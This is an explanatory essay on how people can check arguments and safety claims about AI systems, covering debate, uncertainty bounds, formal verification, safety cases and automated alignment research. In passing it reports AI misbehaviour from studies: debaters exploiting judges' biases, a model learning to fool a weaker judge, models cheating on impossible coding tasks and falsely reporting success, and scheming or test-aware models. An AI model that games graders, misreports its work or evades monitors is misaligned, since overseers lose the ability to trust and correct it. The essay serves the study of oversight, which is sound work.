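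The judge's mistakes lower all the figures in the table. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person may carry out a check incorrectly, whereas the usual theorems assume that an algorithm does the checking. A debater can exploit a consistent human bias by steering the debate towards subclaims that people tend to misjudge.

A correct verdict covers only the claim in dispute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win honestly while choosing and ordering true statements to influence what the judge believes about something else. If an AI system successfully defends a drug's effectiveness, that debate alone gives the judge no reason to accept the impression the system gave of a rival drug.

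## Arguments whose premises are about the world

A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from axioms that almost every mathematician accepts. An argument that a drug works or that an AI system is safe starts from measurements, reports and judgements, any of which may be wrong. Valid reasoning can't remove doubt about those premises, but we can use probability theory to put an upper bound on the doubt they create about the conclusion.

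### Adding up the doubts

The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, so a statement that is 99 per cent likely to be true has an uncertainty of 1 per cent. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of how uncertainty moves through arguments. Its first main result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Patrick Suppes in 1966, is that in any valid argument with premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and conclusion *c*,

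*U*(*c*) ≤ *U*(*p*₁) + … + *U*(*p*ₙ),

where *U* stands for uncertainty. The reason is short. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false.

If a valid argument has twenty premises, each with a 1 per cent chance of being false, its conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being false. The chance reaches 20 per cent only if no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. If the premises are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 18 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 1 per cent. An overseer who doesn't know how the premises are related can be sure only that the conclusion's chance of being false is no more than 20 per cent.

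A valid argument with enough premises can have a false conclusion even when each premise is very likely to be true. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one must win. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose is 99 per cent likely to be true, but together the 100 statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975 that this takes many premises, and that people who reason from two, three or four are unlikely to arrive at a highly improbable conclusion, but an AI system can write an argument with hundreds of premises in minutes.

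Premises that back each other up add less doubt to a conclusion. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineer argues that a plant's shut-off valve works and that at least one of its two sensors works. The premises are that the valve works (1 per cent doubtful), that sensor A works (2 per cent), that sensor B works (2 per cent) and that the operators passed an exam (4 per cent). These doubts add up to 9 per cent, so the conclusion is at most 9 per cent doubtful. Leaving out the exam, which the conclusion doesn't need, lowers that limit to 5 per cent. The conclusion also needs only one working sensor, and the chance that both fail is at most 2 per cent, which lowers the limit to 3 per cent.

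Doubt about the reasoning belongs in the same sum. An overseer who isn't sure that the conclusion follows can add the premise "if all the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", with its own uncertainty. If 20 premises each have an uncertainty of 1 per cent and the reasoning has 5 per cent, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 25 per cent, and a perfect formal proof would lower that limit to 20 per cent.

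### When a word changes its meaning

An argument can also look valid only because one word does two jobs.

> 1. An AI system is safe if it does nothing harmful in testing.
> 2. This system did nothing harmful in testing.
> 3. A safe system can manage a hospital's records without supervision.
> 4. Therefore this system can manage a hospital's records without supervision.

In line 1, "safe" means the system passed its tests. Line 3 is believable only if "safe" means the system will do no harm in use. An overseer can expose the shift by choosing one meaning and writing it out in every line. With the first meaning, line 3 becomes the claim that any system that passed its tests can work unsupervised. With the second, line 1 becomes the claim that harmless behaviour in testing guarantees harmless behaviour in use. Either way, the argument is valid but now has a premise that needs defending.

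A proof assistant would not detect that an argument uses "safe" in more than one sense. It would treat the word as a single symbol and correctly accept the argument, which is valid for any one meaning of that symbol. An expert can compare the formal statement of a theorem about primes with an agreed definition, but "safe" has no agreed definition.

Meanings can also drift gradually. For almost any AI system, it is plausible that if it is safe, a very slightly more capable one is safe too. Applying this premise a hundred times can lead from a spelling checker to a system that could run a country. If each application is 1 per cent doubtful, the doubts add up to 100 per cent, and the safety of the spelling checker gives no guarantee about the last system.

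### What a proof about software leaves open

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and an ordinary program blocks any dose above the limit listed in a table for that drug and body weight. A machine-checked proof could show that the program never lets through a dose above the table's limit. It would not show that the table is right, that somebody weighed the patient correctly, or that a dose below the limit is safe for a patient with failing kidneys.

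Proofs about real software also depend on premises about the world. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but no proof about a program can show that a particular chip has no fault.

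A 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. None was in the communication protocols that the proofs covered, which is a considerable achievement. The bugs came from errors in the proofs' premises: false assumptions about the surrounding software, mistakes in specifications and faults in verification tools.

Some researchers want to extend this method to powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to AI that people can control, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. AI would find the proofs, however long, and people would need to trust only a simple program that checks them.

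*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a fuller framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

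Such proofs are most useful where testing falls short, because a proof covers every situation the world model describes, including those a clever system might seek out, while tests cover only a sample. The model doesn't have to be exact. A model of the hospital could allow for errors of up to 10 per cent in patients' recorded weights, and a proof that doses stay harmless would then hold for any error within that range. Writing the model down also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge.

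Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so they can at best give guarantees about a rough approximation of an AI system's behavior in the physical world over short periods. A broader world model resembles the world more closely, but it is harder to prove anything useful about it. An AI system might also do harm in a way the model omits. For example, a dose-checking program can't stop an AI system from persuading a nurse to ignore it.

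Progress since then has weakened a different objection, that proofs take too much work to write. Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while in 2026 an AI model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Faster proof-writing helps with the verifier but much less with the world model and the specification, since no computer can check whether a definition of "acceptable" covers everything people care about. Proof therefore looks most promising for narrow properties that people can state exactly, such as that one program can't write to another's memory. For a claim such as "this system will not harm anyone", most of the doubt is about the world model and the specification.

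### Safety cases for AI systems

Developers more often defend such claims with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, but not always well. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not dealt with the hazard responsible. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

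Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this type about misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers don't want. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

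Four subclaims support the claim that unknown misalignment of this pervasive kind is "very unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the new models, and tests of the new models. Two of the four conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the new models and the experience with earlier ones could both be misleading.

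Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They accepted the conclusion mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

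That last doubt matters most, because an argument that would have reached the same verdict about a dangerous system is weak evidence about this one. The reviewers' own reason will also stop applying once models become capable enough. An overseer who summarizes the review as "METR agreed that the risk is low" would miss both points.

The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have discovered this by checking its logic.

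METR had reached a similar split verdict in March 2026, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence has some value, but thirty days without an incident show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of one on a similar day is below about 10 per cent. Even a much longer record can mislead, as the Nimrod's three decades of service did.

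In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

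A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but when the conclusion is about the world, the additional evidence for it often comes from outside the document. An overseer therefore has to know what else is known about the system, and sometimes can't find out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

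Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they should have to trust only its honesty. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. For example, an overseer can't add up "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". She would rather have outside investigators form specific hypotheses about the risk, test them in many ways and publish the evidence. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

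### When neither experiment nor proof can decide

Anthropic and METR could run tests on the models they disagreed about, but for some questions nobody knows what to test. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. In what he calls normal science, reviewers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they can't use experiments or proofs and have to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where he believes humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

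Philosophers have many valid arguments. For example, suppose that anything that processes information exactly as a human brain does is conscious, and that a computer could do so. It follows that a computer could be conscious. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd will reject a premise, which is as logical as accepting the conclusion.

Adams's theorem implies that a reader who is 5 per cent doubtful about each of two premises can consistently be at most 10 per cent doubtful about a conclusion that follows from them. If the reader is 60 per cent doubtful about the conclusion, at least one of these opinions has to change, but the theorem doesn't determine which. So when an AI system writes a fluent argument from plausible premises to a surprising conclusion, the reader has reason to recheck the premises, even if no step is wrong.

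Thinking settles some conceptual questions, especially by counterexample. Edmund Gettier's three-page 1963 paper convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. But there is no comparable way to show that a definition has no counterexample, so an overseer is much better equipped to reject a conceptual argument than to accept one.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People can judge the research directly or with help from AI, such as debate, though he doubts that such help would let untrained online workers assess new work in string theory. They can evaluate the process by studying how a system behaves on problems whose answers they can check, then predicting how it behaves on the rest. He thinks this could be extremely powerful if the system isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. As with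 the model that had learned quus instead of addition, the prediction is less reliable the more the two sets of problems differ.

### Whether AI can check that AI is safe

Both kinds of difficulty arise in alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope to hand over much of this work to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is a co-author.

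They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does research to estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new systems, which then help to assess their successors. This resembles the argument that starts from the spelling checker, because small doubts can add up. If each assessment leaves a 1 per cent doubt, the total over 20 generations can be as high as 20 per cent.

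Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful system would betray its users when the stakes are high, because giving it the chance would be dangerous. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. With a dangerous AI system, people might act on a mistaken judgement before anyone corrects it.

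Human researchers face the same problem, but the paper offers five reasons why AI-written research could make it worse. They are not equally strong.

Training for human approval, like training against an AI grader, leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Google DeepMind's debate experiment supports this: a model trained against a weaker judge soon learned to fool it. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' figures for impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These are cases of models making false claims under pressure, but the developers caught them, so they are not evidence of errors that nobody can detect. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so AI differs from them only in degree, and the difference shrinks if developers reward something harder to fake, such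 as correct predictions of experiments.

An AI may make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, which is a reason to trust its arguments less. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This reason is strongest for the first few mistakes of each type, because people can easily search for a mistake once they know about it. The evidence from mathematics is mixed, since many of the gaps that referees found in AI-written proofs were of a familiar kind.

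**Correlated results.** Suppose ten papers each report a test that the new system passed. A system that isn't scheming always passes such a test, a scheming one passes half the time, and before the tests the system was as likely to be scheming as not. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the tests can't detect scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9 per cent, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would barely change it.

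This is the most serious of the five reasons, because it applies even if every paper reports its results correctly and its uncertainty honestly. AI systems that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and models from different companies also tend to make some of the same errors. Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists once did about the aether, but rival groups of people probably vary more than copies of one model.

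**Volume.** AI can write papers faster than people can read them. OpenAI, for example, released 722 manuscripts in a day. An overseer can read a random sample to get a fair estimate of how many papers contain errors that a reader would catch, but this won't reveal an assumption that all the papers share and no reader questions. Letting an AI system pick the most important papers is worse, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, because the overseer then depends on that system's judgement of what is important.

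**Arguments that people can't evaluate.** A solution for systems far more capable than people might use concepts that no person understands. This is the most speculative reason, and an overseer's obvious defence is to refuse the argument. Refusing means giving up a solution that might be right, and competition may make it hard to refuse, but it keeps the overseer from accepting a hidden error.

More optimistic researchers have three main replies. Carlsmith expects a good deal from experiments because he thinks much alignment research resembles normal science. Researchers can build a model with a known hidden goal, see which methods detect it and discard those that don't. He proposes automating this empirical work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Bowkis and colleagues answer that researchers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people,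 and that the methods may fail on stronger ones. This is a real limit on feedback, but it still leaves researchers with some. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, experiments on the current one should at least show which methods have begun to fail.

The second reply appeals to formal methods, which have become much more powerful since the two works appeared. They remove doubt about any part of the research that someone can state as a theorem, but they can't establish whether an honesty test measures honesty.

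The third is that judging work is easier than producing it, as Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022. This is clearly true of some tasks. Finding the two factors of a large number can take years, but checking them by multiplication takes a moment. It is less clearly true of a claim such as "the evidence as a whole shows that this system is safe", because a reviewer has to consider which experiments nobody ran and which results the summary left out, and may have to repeat much of the work.

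Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that the same problem will slow the automation of other fields, giving many people a commercial reason to solve it. But he adds that a mistake in those fields may matter less, and that the solution could arrive too late.

The institute's argument makes a good case that undetected errors are possible and that ordinary review would not rule them out. It doesn't establish how common they would be, because its premises about reviewers and future AI systems are uncertain and nobody has measured them together. Bowkis and colleagues propose a suitable experiment in which one team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training ended, so that the right answers are known but the systems haven't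 seen them.

### Examining the premises

An overseer can begin by listing the premises and noting where the support for each comes from. The table does this for the hospital's dose-checking program and the conclusion that the next patient will not receive a harmful dose. The figures are illustrative.

| Premise | Source of support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program blocks every dose above the table's limit | Machine-checked proof | Almost none |
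| The table has the right limit for this drug | Two pharmacists compared it with published guidance | 0.2% |
| The recorded weight is right | An audit found 6 errors in 1,000 records | 0.6% |
| A dose below the limit is harmless to this patient | A doctor's general judgement | 3% |
| Staff will not override the program | None | Unknown |

The proof is the most impressive item, but it now needs the least attention. The first four doubts add up to about 3.8 per cent, but the overseer can't put a useful limit on the total doubt without finding out how often staff override the program. After that, the most important thing to check is the doctor's judgement. Asking specifically about patients with kidney disease would help more than a second proof.

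Labels also show when premises share a source. If the AI system that suggests the doses also summarised the published guidance for the pharmacists, one error could make both the dose and the limit wrong. Premises that come only from the developer need a separate label, because the developer usually has an interest in the conclusion.

For each doubtful premise, the overseer should look for a test that would probably give a different result if the premise were false. Testing the program on another hundred routine prescriptions would be of little use to the hospital, because the program would handle them correctly even if it failed on unusual ones. Records that give a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or that list several interacting drugs, are more likely to expose a fault. It helps to write down in advance which result would lead to rejection, since almost any result is easy to explain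 away afterwards.

An argument's persuasiveness should count for very little if its author chose the argument for being persuasive. An argument that would seem equally convincing whether its conclusion was true or false should leave the reader's probability for that conclusion unchanged. Selection can make a body of evidence misleading, though it doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid. For example, ten favourable studies are weaker evidence if researchers ran forty than if they ran only those ten.

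An overseer should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran, what happened to any that the argument doesn't report, and whether anyone was told to argue for a particular answer. As with a doubtful proof, the overseer can also ask the AI system to argue the opposite, then test the premises where the two arguments differ.
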